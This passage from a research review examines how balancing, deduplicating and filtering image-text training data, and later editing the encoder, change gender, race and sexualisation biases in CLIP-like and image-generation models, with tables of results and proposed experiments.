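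for every group and label, where $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_D$ are small tolerances. The first condition gives each group its target share of the whole dataset. The second gives it the same share among the pairs with each label. Many weightings can meet these conditions, so M4 looks for the one that stays closest to a chosen average weight $\eta$. When it can't meet all the conditions at once, it accepts some violations at a cost.

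The algorithm goes through the pairs one at a time and keeps a price for each condition, which rises while the weighted data violate it:

1. It computes a vector $a$ that records how the pair pushes each condition towards or away from violation.
2. It sets the pair's weight to $q = \eta - (v^\top a + \mu)/u$, cut off at 0 and $Q$. Here $v$ holds the prices, $\mu$ keeps the average weight at $\eta$, and $u$ is larger for pairs that the curator particularly wants to keep.
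3. It raises or lowers the prices according to $q$ and $a$, then moves to the next pair.

Suppose every image shows either a man or a woman, the target is half of each, and most pilots are men. Let $\eta$ be 0.9, $u$ be 1 and $\mu$ be 0, and let the penalty for having too few women among pilots be 0.4. For a male pilot, the entry in $a$ is 0.5, so his weight falls to 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. For a female pilot, the entry is −0.5, so her weight rises to 1.1 and is then capped at 1.

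Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used the weights as probabilities of keeping a pair. They met the balancing conditions by removing about 10% of the pairs. They still trained the new models on a billion examples, using some of them twice.

### Effects on the two kinds of bias

Models trained on the balanced data had less representation bias (a weaker tendency to match ImageNet photographs with "man" rather than "woman") and less association bias (smaller gender differences in how strongly they matched people with occupations). They could still tell men from women about as well as before, so the biases did not fall simply because the models had lost that ability. Further training on the original data did not reduce representation bias, and it increased association bias.

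The clearest effect sizes come from two larger runs with SigLIP, which differs from CLIP in judging each image and text separately as a match or a mismatch. Both models trained on 10 billion examples from a version of WebLI without poorly matched pairs, one with balancing and one without. The researchers showed each model a photograph of a man and one of a woman, and asked which person had a given occupation. The score is the difference between how often the model chose each gender, in percentage points, for the occupation with the largest difference:

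| Photographs | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP (everyday scenes) | 28.4 | 20.5 |

The measured bias fell by 12% to 28%. On FairFace, the model went from choosing the favoured gender about 69% of the time to about 65%, so most of the bias remained. The table gives one figure per model, without a range over seeds, and the worst occupation may differ between the two models. The results are still good evidence that changing the data can weaken an association, because bias fell on all three collections and the many smaller runs showed the same trend.

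The two biases also responded differently to when the model saw balanced data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained some models on balanced data for only the first or last 10% of the run, and others on balanced data for all but the first or last 10%, using the original data for the remainder. Representation bias depended mostly on which data came last, even if it made up only a tenth of the training. Association bias changed gradually with the total time on balanced data, whether it came first or last.

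One possible reason is that representation bias is a single overall lean towards one group, which a short period of training can shift, while association bias consists of many separate links between groups and words. Fine-tuning on balanced data therefore reduces representation bias quickly but reduces association bias only weakly. A study that tested removing influential pairs only by fine-tuning an existing CLIP model could likewise underestimate the effect of training without them from the start.

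### Cockpits, machines and other proxies

A bias can survive even when the data contain no direct link between gender and occupation. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which men and women are equally common among pilots. CLIP may still associate "pilot" with men if pictures of machines elsewhere in the data mostly include men, because cockpits look like machines.

The embedding of "pilot" could pick up a gender association from the embedding of a related word. Suppose it is half the embedding of "machine" plus a part that is equally similar to both genders. If "machine" is more similar to men than to women by 0.04, "pilot" will be more similar to men by 0.02. Deleting more pictures of male pilots could offset this difference, but the pictures of machines cause it.

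To cut such indirect links, the researchers used a language model to generate a list of 42 proxies that might connect gender with occupation, including "briefcase", "tools", "helmet", "sewing" and "computer". They then trained more models on data in which gender was also uncorrelated with these proxies. This reduced representation bias further, especially in models with longer embeddings and more training, but association bias was higher than when they balanced only gender and occupation.

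Alabdulmohsin and colleagues think the added conditions competed with the original ones. Two genders and 42 proxies add at least 84 conditions, and when M4 can't meet them all, it may leave gender and occupation less balanced. Their causal analysis gives a second possible reason, which is that balancing only some of the proxies can strengthen the indirect link through the others, so balancing an incomplete list may be worse than balancing none.

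Influence scores could help because they don't require a list of proxies. If pictures of machines contribute to the link between "pilot" and men, accurate scores would rank some of them highly even though their captions never mention pilots, but none of these experiments tested this.

### Fewer pictures of people

The balanced CLIP models were better on average at classifying images but worse at retrieval, which means finding the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues traced both changes to the smaller number of people in the balanced data. An object detector found about 25% fewer adults after balancing, although M4 removed only about 10% of the pairs. ImageNet has few labels for people. The researchers tested retrieval on MS COCO, where about 40% of the images have captions that mention people. When they dropped pictures of people at random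 instead of using M4, classification again improved and retrieval again got worse.

The second M4 condition may explain why the algorithm removed so many pictures of people. In a demonstration, the researchers set the target at 12% of all pairs for men and 12% for women. Men and women must then each appear in 12% of the pairs labelled "pilot" too. Pictures of pilots show people far more often than the average web image does, so M4 has to remove pictures of both men and women, even when the two are already equally common among pilots.

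Removing pictures could also explain some of the improvement in bias. A model trained on fewer pictures of people with occupations may learn weaker links between people and occupations, whether or not the remaining pictures are balanced. The models trained after random removal of people would have been a good control, but the paper reports only their classification and retrieval results. Without their bias scores, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from balance.

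Balancing does not have to reduce retrieval accuracy. In the two SigLIP runs, the share of MS COCO images with a correct caption among the top five rose from 86.0% to 87.1% with balancing, and ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.5%. The researchers also tried keeping the pictures of people and replacing words such as "she" and "gentlemen" with "the person" and "people". This largely avoided the change in quality, but they left its effect on bias for later work.

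### Later models from Google

In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) applied the same balancing method to a much larger training run of 40 billion examples. Representation bias fell sharply in the large version. The original SigLIP model of that size scored "man" above "woman" for 85.5% of random images, which is 35.5 percentage points from an even split, compared with 7.3 points for SigLIP 2.

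More data alone probably did not cause this. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained SigLIP models on 1, 10 and 100 billion unbalanced image-text pairs, with the same amount of training for each. In their largest model, the preference for "man" was 86.8%, 85.0% and 86.6% respectively. They also compared pairs of occupations, such as nurse and doctor or secretary and manager, and found no reduction in association bias from 10 billion to 100 billion image-text pairs.

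However, SigLIP 2 differs from SigLIP in more than balancing. Tschannen and colleagues also added captioning and other tasks to the training and used data that was one-tenth non-English. They credit the balanced data for the lower bias, but they didn't train a version of SigLIP 2 without balancing. They also report no results for association bias, although the filter was meant to reduce it.

The smaller SigLIP 2 models improved less. For one with a ViT-B encoder, representation bias fell from 35.6 to 19.4 points. Tschannen and colleagues find that larger models tend to be less biased, but size made almost no difference in the original SigLIP. The smaller models also had an extra final training stage of 4 billion examples, in which a larger model helped choose the pairs. Since representation bias depends mostly on the last data a model is trained on, this stage might have undone part of the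 improvement.

### Removing near-duplicates from LAION-400M

Removing pairs for reasons unrelated to fairness can also change a model's bias. *FairDeDup* (Slyman, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested this with SemDeDup, a method that saves computation by removing images with nearly the same content. SemDeDup embeds the images with CLIP, divides them into clusters, and keeps only the image farthest from its cluster's centre in each group of near-duplicates.

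"FairDeDup: Detecting and Mitigating Vision-Language Fairness Disparities in Semantic Dataset Deduplication" compares one CLIP design trained on three datasets: the 375 million LAION-400M pairs that were still available to download, half of those pairs chosen by SemDeDup, and half chosen by the paper's own method, FairDeDup. FairDeDup keeps whichever near-duplicate is closest to the least represented group in its cluster. The groups are 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone and race, described in words. The method balances each cluster separately so that extra pictures of female nurses can't make up for missing pictures of female doctors.

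To measure bias, they had the models choose among 52 labels for people in FACET, and compared how often each group received the correct label. These are the gaps between groups as proportions, averaged over the labels or for the worst label:

| Groups and measure | All pairs | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women, average | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| Men and women, worst label | 0.303 | 0.346 | 0.298 |
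| Lighter and darker skin, average | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.105 |
| Lighter and darker skin, worst label | 0.354 | 0.342 | 0.320 |
| Middle-aged and younger, average | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Middle-aged and older, average | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.087 |

SemDeDup increased the gender gaps and slightly reduced the age gaps, while its effect on skin tone depended on the measure. FairDeDup did better in most comparisons but increased the average gap between middle-aged and younger people. Results on a FairFace search test were also mixed. The MaxSkew score for gender rose from 0.123 to 0.153 with SemDeDup and to 0.125 with FairDeDup. For race, it fell from 0.432 to 0.401 with SemDeDup and to 0.372 with FairDeDup. All three models had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, so an ordinary test of quality would not have shown these changes.

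The study is weak evidence about the size of any one effect. Many of the differences are small enough to be noise, and the tables give one result per dataset without showing how much results vary between training runs. All the models made 16 passes over their data, so those trained on half the pairs also had about half as much training, and no model was trained on a random half for comparison. The removals also may not have changed the mix of people much. When Slyman and colleagues pruned the FACET images directly, the share showing people other than men fell from 32.9% to 31.9% with SemDeDup and 32.3% with FairDeDup.

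### The cost of reaching parity

Balancing a single concept by deletion can remove most of its data. Suppose 800 images captioned "nurse" show women and 200 show men. To reach parity, a researcher has to delete 600 of the images of women, or 60% of the concept's data. If the split were 900 to 100, the loss would be 80%. Such losses may not show in M4's overall figure of 10% because most pairs in a web dataset have nothing to do with occupations.

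Reweighting keeps every image. If each image of a woman counts 0.625 times and each image of a man 2.5 times, both groups have a total weight of 500. Unequal weights still waste some information, which the effective sample size measures:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{800 \times 0.625^2 + 200 \times 2.5^2} = 640.$$

| Method | Images of women and men | Effective number | Main risk |
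|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 600 | 200 and 200 | 400 | The model learns less about nurses |
| Reweight | 800 and 200 | 640 | The model memorises the 200 images of men |
| Add 600 | 800 and 800 | 1,600 | The new images differ in style or setting |

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues deleted pairs instead of reweighting them because earlier studies of classifiers had found that deletion worked better. A large network that sees its data many times can fit every example whatever its weight, so the weights may have little effect. The researchers consider this less of a problem when a model trains on billions of pairs and sees them only a few times.

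Rebalancing is also difficult in CLIP because each pair serves as a wrong answer for the other pairs in its batch. Multiplying a pair's own loss terms by 2.5 does not change that role. Drawing the pair 2.5 times as often changes both its own contribution to the loss and its role as a wrong answer, but any two copies in the same batch would count as wrong answers for each other.

Adding pairs avoids losing data, but someone has to find or make them. If all the new pictures of male nurses came from one stock-photo site, CLIP might learn to recognise the site's lighting instead of weakening the link between nurses and women. Adding or reweighting pairs may still be the only practical choice for race. According to Girrbach and colleagues' labels, LAION-400M shows about four times as many White people as Black people, so balancing the two groups by deletion alone would remove about three quarters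 of the pictures of White people. The researchers list tests of race bias on rebalanced data as future work.

Equal counts may also fail to bring the bias to zero, because CLIP leans towards men overall. Balancing may delete more pairs than necessary. In the D3M study, correcting a face classifier by removing examples chosen for their influence took a third as many removals as balancing the groups would have.

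### The missing comparison

These CLIP experiments leave open whether influence scores find better pairs to remove than a count of genders and captions. Testing this would require several versions of the same dataset, with the same number of pairs removed from each. For the association between "nurse" and women, they could be:

| Pairs removed | Question |
|---|---|
| None | How strong is the association in the full data? |
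| Pairs with the highest estimated effect on the gap | Do influence scores find the source? |
| Pairs about nurses that an audit flagged as sexualised or demeaning | Does the association come from openly harmful content? |
| Random pictures of women captioned "nurse", up to parity | Are labels enough? |
| Random pairs from the whole dataset | What does losing data do by itself? |

The smallest list determines how many pairs the first test has to remove from each of the four reduced versions. If an audit flags only 5,000 pairs about nurses, each version loses 5,000 pairs. A second test could leave out the audit's list and remove more pairs. All models should see the same total number of examples and train on the changed data from the start, since association bias depends on how long a model trains on the data.

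LAION-400M would suit this experiment because Girrbach and colleagues have labelled the people in it. Training on five versions of the dataset with five seeds each would take 25 runs, a sixth of the number of models Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained. At the size they used, the runs would take about 33 days on the same 64 chips, plus the time to compute the influence scores.

Five training runs per version, each with a different seed, would be enough to detect a large effect. In the earlier example, the gap was 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.002 between runs. Five runs per version would then give an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.004, or 13% of the gap. With three runs per version, the change would have to be about 0.006, or 20% of the gap, to have the same chance of being detected.

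The final measurements should use words and photographs that were not involved in choosing the pairs. If the influence scores came from FairFace and the word "nurse", the researchers could test the retrained models on PHASE, the set of photographs used in the earlier comparison of 29 OpenCLIP models. PHASE has labels for gender, skin tone, ethnicity and age. MS COCO has gender and skin-tone labels for another 3,756 photographs. Neither collection is balanced, and Ramos and colleagues use only photographs in which everyone belongs to the same group for the attribute they are testing. The test words should include a related one, such as "midwife", and an unrelated one, such as "bicycle". The gap for the unrelated word should not change.

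## Filtering out sexual, hateful and dehumanising pairs

M4 removes ordinary pairs to balance a dataset, but dataset makers more often remove pairs to avoid distributing pornography, hate speech or graphic violence. That is a good reason to filter even if the trained model stays the same. Filtering may also weaken a model's harmful associations, but the remaining pairs can carry the same ones. Filters also remove harmless pairs, which can create new imbalances.

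### How filters choose pairs

Most image filters give each picture a score and drop everything above a threshold. OpenAI did this for its image generator DALL·E 2, according to *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022). It trained classifiers for violent and sexual images on a few hundred examples, then had people label more images, some that the classifiers had flagged and others that resembled images they had missed. OpenAI set the threshold to catch nearly all the bad images, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

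Such losses are hard to avoid when the unwanted content is rare. Suppose 10,000 of a million images are sexual, and a classifier catches 99% of these but also flags 4% of the harmless ones. It removes 9,900 sexual images and 39,600 harmless ones, so 80% of the images it removes are harmless.

Word lists and text classifiers check only the caption. A word list misses a pornographic picture with a plain caption and removes a harmless one whose caption contains a listed word. Text classifiers use the whole caption, but earlier research found that hate-speech detectors flag text by African Americans as offensive more often than other text. A hate-speech filter could therefore remove harmless pairs about the people it is supposed to protect.

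Filters based on image-text similarity, like the one LAION used, check only whether an image matches its caption, so an accurately captioned pornographic image can pass. Rachel Hong and colleagues examined this kind of filter in *Who's in and who's out?*, using 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, the collection behind DataComp. DataComp's makers had already removed pairs that their classifiers flagged as sexual or toxic. Even so, about 1% of a sample of 400,000 pairs came from websites that the internet company Cloudflare categorises as pornographic, violent or extremist. Hong's team read the texts of these 4,104 pairs and found 211 that were sexually explicit.

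Hong and colleagues then kept only the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP similarity, and 11 of the 211 explicit texts remained. The similarity filter removed 95% of the explicit texts, compared with 70% of all pairs, although it wasn't designed for this purpose. They estimate that 250,000 to 450,000 such texts would survive in the full pool of 12.8 billion pairs. That range is too narrow for an estimate based on 11 cases, since sampling error alone would give about 180,000 to 630,000. They also looked only at English texts from the flagged websites and did not inspect the images, so the total amount of explicit material is probably larger.

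### Whom the filters leave out

Hong and colleagues also compared how often pairs about different groups passed the similarity filter. Texts with words such as "lesbian", "gay", "bisexual" and "transgender" passed less often than texts with other identity words. Among about 11,000 images with a single face, Amazon's face-analysis program labelled 42.1% more faces as male than as female before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, so the share labelled female fell from about 41% to 38%. The researchers call this exclusion amplification because the filter removes a larger share of a group that was already underrepresented.

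The pattern does not hold for every group. Among faces grouped by race using CLIP embeddings, the filter kept Black faces at the highest rate and Asian faces at the lowest, although White faces made up two thirds of the images. The researchers caution that pass rates may also reflect differences between websites. For example, pairs about one group might come more often from sites with accurate alt text.

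The filter also changed how often some words appear alongside words for men or women. Texts containing "technology" or "career" passed more often if they also had a word for men, while texts containing "queen" or "girl" passed more often with a word for women. Hong and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered pairs, but it would probably learn stronger stereotypes for these words, since co-occurrence in captions predicts CLIP's gender bias fairly well.

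Filters for sexual content can remove even more when the web often sexualises a group. In *SoUnD Framework*, Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2023) used LAION-400M to demonstrate a method for auditing how datasets represent people. They found sexual content around queer identity terms, and filtering out that content might remove nearly half the instances of some terms. They describe the analysis as a toy example and give no error rates for their classifiers, so it is unclear how much of the removed material would be harmless.

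*Queering the Audits* (2026) describes a workshop in which four participants discussed a hypothetical model for removing explicit images from social media. They argued that such classifiers flag queer bodies regardless of context, and that platforms therefore disproportionately remove posts by drag performers and transgender people. The workshop did not measure error rates. A dataset maker could measure them by having people identify harmless pictures of different groups, then comparing how often the filter flags each group's pictures.

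### The missing women in DALL·E 2's data

OpenAI tested its filters by training one version of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. The filtered version produced less explicit and violent content. But it produced almost exclusively men for the prompt "a ceo", while the unfiltered version produced more men than women.

OpenAI compared the captions before and after filtering and found that the frequency of "woman" had fallen by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. It suggests that the original data showed women in sexual contexts more often, and that the classifiers may also have been biased. If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to 48% of their combined uses, a small change compared with the one in the pictures of CEOs. OpenAI does not report how many men and women the CEO images showed after filtering, so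 it is unclear whether the filters changed the ratio of men to women more in those images or the generator exaggerated a small shift.

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by reweighting. The developers trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, and gave each remaining image the weight

$$w = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{filtered} \mid \text{image})}.$$

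An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. They used a simple linear classifier on CLIP embeddings, because a more powerful one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of the broad categories the filter affected. With the weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1% of their original values, and on the examples they had found, the generator behaved much more like one trained on unfiltered data. The weighting restores the gender balance of the original data but does not reduce the bias already there.

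The word counts apply to CLIP too, because they describe image-text pairs rather than the model trained on them. The effect on the generator is weaker evidence about CLIP. An image generator is trained to reproduce the mix of its training images, so it should draw fewer women if the data contain fewer. CLIP is trained only to match captions with images. If a filter removed images of women evenly across all captions, CLIP's association between "CEO" and men might hardly change, but removing them mainly from captions about CEOs would probably strengthen it. This is an inference, since OpenAI reports no such test on CLIP.

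For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for graphic sexual content and hateful imagery. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that this reduced the model's bias against generating women, but gives no figures.

### Models trained on filtered data

The best controlled evidence on removing harmful images also comes from an image generator. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same model on about 8 million AI-generated images with different shares of unsafe ones, such as sexual, violent or hateful pictures. They then tested each version with 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them written to elicit unsafe images:

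| Unsafe images in training data | Unsafe images generated |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% (original data) | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Removing all the flagged images reduced unsafe output by about a fifth. When the researchers removed every image that any of four classifiers flagged, 13.6% of the output was still unsafe. With harmless prompts, the rate was about 1% regardless of the training data. A second training run gave nearly the same results at three of the levels, so chance is unlikely to explain the trend.

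The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images in the training data, 20.6% of output was unsafe when the dataset had 7.94 million images and 26.2% when it had one million. If CLIP behaves similarly, the modest rise in the share of hateful captions from LAION-400M to LAION-2B-en would matter more than the large rise in their number. But how often each kind of unsafe content appeared did not predict its effect. Weapons appeared in 37.5% of the unsafe training images but accounted for only 0.8 of the 4.1 percentage points that the original unsafe images added.

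Some of the remaining unsafe output came from the text encoder, which the researchers had taken from another model and left unchanged. Replacing it with a version of CLIP modified for safety lowered the rate of unsafe output from 16.6% to 9.6%. A CLIP model trained from scratch would not inherit associations from an existing encoder, so filtering might work better for CLIP than for this generator, though this remains untested.

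A short search of preprints in October 2026 found no study that trained the same CLIP design on the same web data with and without a filter for sexual or hateful pairs. The search was not exhaustive. The closest comparison is in a paper on modifying CLIP for safety. Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023), in *Safe-CLIP*, compared OpenAI's CLIP with a model trained on DataComp-1B, whose makers had filtered out sexual content. They gave each model unsafe texts and had it pick the best match from 1,000 unsafe images and 10,000 random images from LAION-400M. The unsafe images came from the training data of NudeNet, a nudity detector, from a list of pornographic web addresses, and from SMID, a set of photographs of moral and immoral scenes. The table shows how often the top result was unsafe, including for Safe-CLIP, the modified model:

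| Model | NudeNet | Web addresses | SMID |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 57.1% | 55.2% | 47.8% |
| DataComp-1B model | 55.6% | 49.7% | 64.0% |
| Safe-CLIP | 8.4% | 9.8% | 16.7% |

The DataComp-1B model returned sexual images only slightly less often than OpenAI's, and unsafe SMID images more often. This is weak evidence about filtering, because the two datasets differ in many other ways. The difference between the models also depends on the set-up. In a similar test in *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025), the rates on NudeNet images were 99.6% for OpenAI's model and 89.5% for the DataComp-1B model, which also did better on SMID.

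More importantly, these tests use texts that describe unsafe content, so matching a sexual description to a sexual image is the correct result. A test of harmful associations would use neutral words such as "Latina" or "nurse" and count how often the model returns sexual images.

### Three kinds of harmful association

How much deletion can help depends on where an association comes from. In the simplest case, it comes directly from explicit pairs, such as the pornographic images with "Latina" in the caption that Birhane and colleagues found in LAION-400M. Deleting these pairs should weaken the association if enough ordinary pairs with the word remain. Suppose 60 of every 100 pairs with an identity term are sexual, and a filter removes 80% of them along with 5% of the others. That leaves 12 sexual pairs and 38 ordinary ones, so the sexual share falls from 60% to 24%. But the filter has also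 removed half the pairs with that term, so the model may learn less about the people the term describes. Adding ordinary pairs could prevent this. These are inferences, since none of the studies above deleted such pairs and retrained CLIP.

Pairs can also sexualise women without being explicit. A swimwear advertisement or a caption about an actress's body may fall well below a filter's threshold. If 5 of every 100 pictures of women were explicit and 15 were suggestive, removing the explicit ones would only reduce the sexualised share from 20% to 16% (15 of the remaining 95). A stricter threshold would catch more suggestive pictures, but it would probably also remove more harmless pictures of women, as happened with DALL·E 2.

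DALL·E 3 offers some evidence that filtering explicit images does not solve this problem. OpenAI had removed the most explicit images from the training data, yet an early version sometimes produced suggestive pictures for innocent prompts, including one about a picnic. OpenAI found this particularly noticeable for women. The cause could have been explicit images that the filters missed, ordinary images that sexualise women, or both.

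Dehumanising labels are harder to explain. When CLIP labels a Black person's face as an animal, racist captions may have taught it to associate the two directly. Its training data may also have included too few images of Black people with ordinary captions for it to match their faces well with words for "person". Suppose a face from a well-represented group has a similarity of 0.22 to "human being" and 0.20 to "animal". If a face from a poorly represented group scored 0.19 for "human being" and the same 0.20 for "animal", CLIP would choose the animal label even without any special link between the group and animals.

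These two explanations call for different remedies. Removing racist captions should help if they caused the association, but it would do little about a shortage of ordinary pairs. It could make the shortage worse if the filter wrongly flagged harmless text by or about Black people. Before looking for pairs to remove, a researcher can compare each group's similarity to "animal" and to "human being". An unusually high similarity to "animal" would suggest a direct association, while an unusually low similarity to "human being" would be more consistent with sparse data. Neither result would be conclusive, because either problem can affect both similarities in a shared embedding space.

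Sparse data alone probably does not explain the labels that Agarwal and colleagues found. OpenAI's model gave these labels most often to Black faces and almost never to East Asian ones, yet LAION-400M shows more Black people than East Asian people, according to Girrbach and colleagues' annotations. If OpenAI's data had a similar mix and sparsity were the only cause, East Asian faces should have received the labels at a higher rate than Black faces. The content of the captions or the appearance of the pictures probably matters too.

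### Changing the encoder instead

Developers can also change a trained model without altering its training data. To make Safe-CLIP, Poppi and colleagues built a set of 165,000 examples, each with a safe image and caption and an unsafe version of both. They used a language model to rewrite safe captions as unsafe ones, and an image generator to illustrate the unsafe captions. They then fine-tuned CLIP to place the unsafe captions and images close to the safe ones, while keeping the embeddings of safe content near their original positions.

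In text-to-image search, this fine-tuning cut the share of unsafe results for NudeNet images from 57.1% to 8.4%, as the table shows. Picking at random from 1,000 unsafe and 10,000 other images would return an unsafe one about 9% of the time, so for these queries the model no longer returned unsafe images more often than chance. The effect was smaller when the query was an unsafe image and the model had to choose a text. The share of unsafe results then fell from 65.6% to 28.8% for NudeNet images, and only from 41.4% to 34.5% for SMID.

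The fine-tuning also made CLIP worse at ordinary tasks. In tests by Yousaf and colleagues, average zero-shot accuracy on 11 datasets was 74.3% for the original CLIP and 52.2% for Safe-CLIP. They attribute much of this drop to poorly matched training examples. In one, Safe-CLIP learned to move a caption about a gun next to a child towards a caption about a cake. Their method, SafeR-CLIP, moves each unsafe caption towards the most similar safe one. It reached 60.2%, recovering 8.0 of the 22.1 percentage points lost, and returned fewer unsafe search results than Safe-CLIP. Fine-tuning on safe examples alone lowered accuracy to 67.3%, so about a third of Safe-CLIP's loss may come from fine-tuning on a small dataset rather than from the safety training.

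For social stereotypes, a newer method edits the embeddings as the model runs. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a sparse autoencoder to CLIP. This small network rewrites an embedding as a much longer list of values, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the embedding from that list. The method selects values that are active for at least 90% of the examples of one group but fall below that threshold for every other group. Setting the strongest of these to zero removes some of the information about, for example, gender from the reconstructed embedding. The method then mixes the result with the original embedding to preserve other information.

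Making this edit to the text encoder of one CLIP model reduced the MaxSkew score for gender in occupation searches from 0.335 to 0.162. The overrepresented gender's share of the results fell from about 1.40 times its share of the collection to 1.18 times. In a larger CLIP model, editing the image encoder reduced the score from 0.315 to 0.204, while editing the text encoder reduced it only to 0.276.

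These results don't show where the bias came from. Removing gender information can weaken the association between men and "CEO" whether CLIP learned it from captions about CEOs, pictures of offices, or many small effects across the dataset. An and colleagues need examples with group labels to find the values to switch off, but they don't need CLIP's training pairs. Their method could therefore help even when the training data are unpublished, as with OpenAI's CLIP. But it leaves the training data unchanged, so a new model trained on the same pairs could learn the association again.
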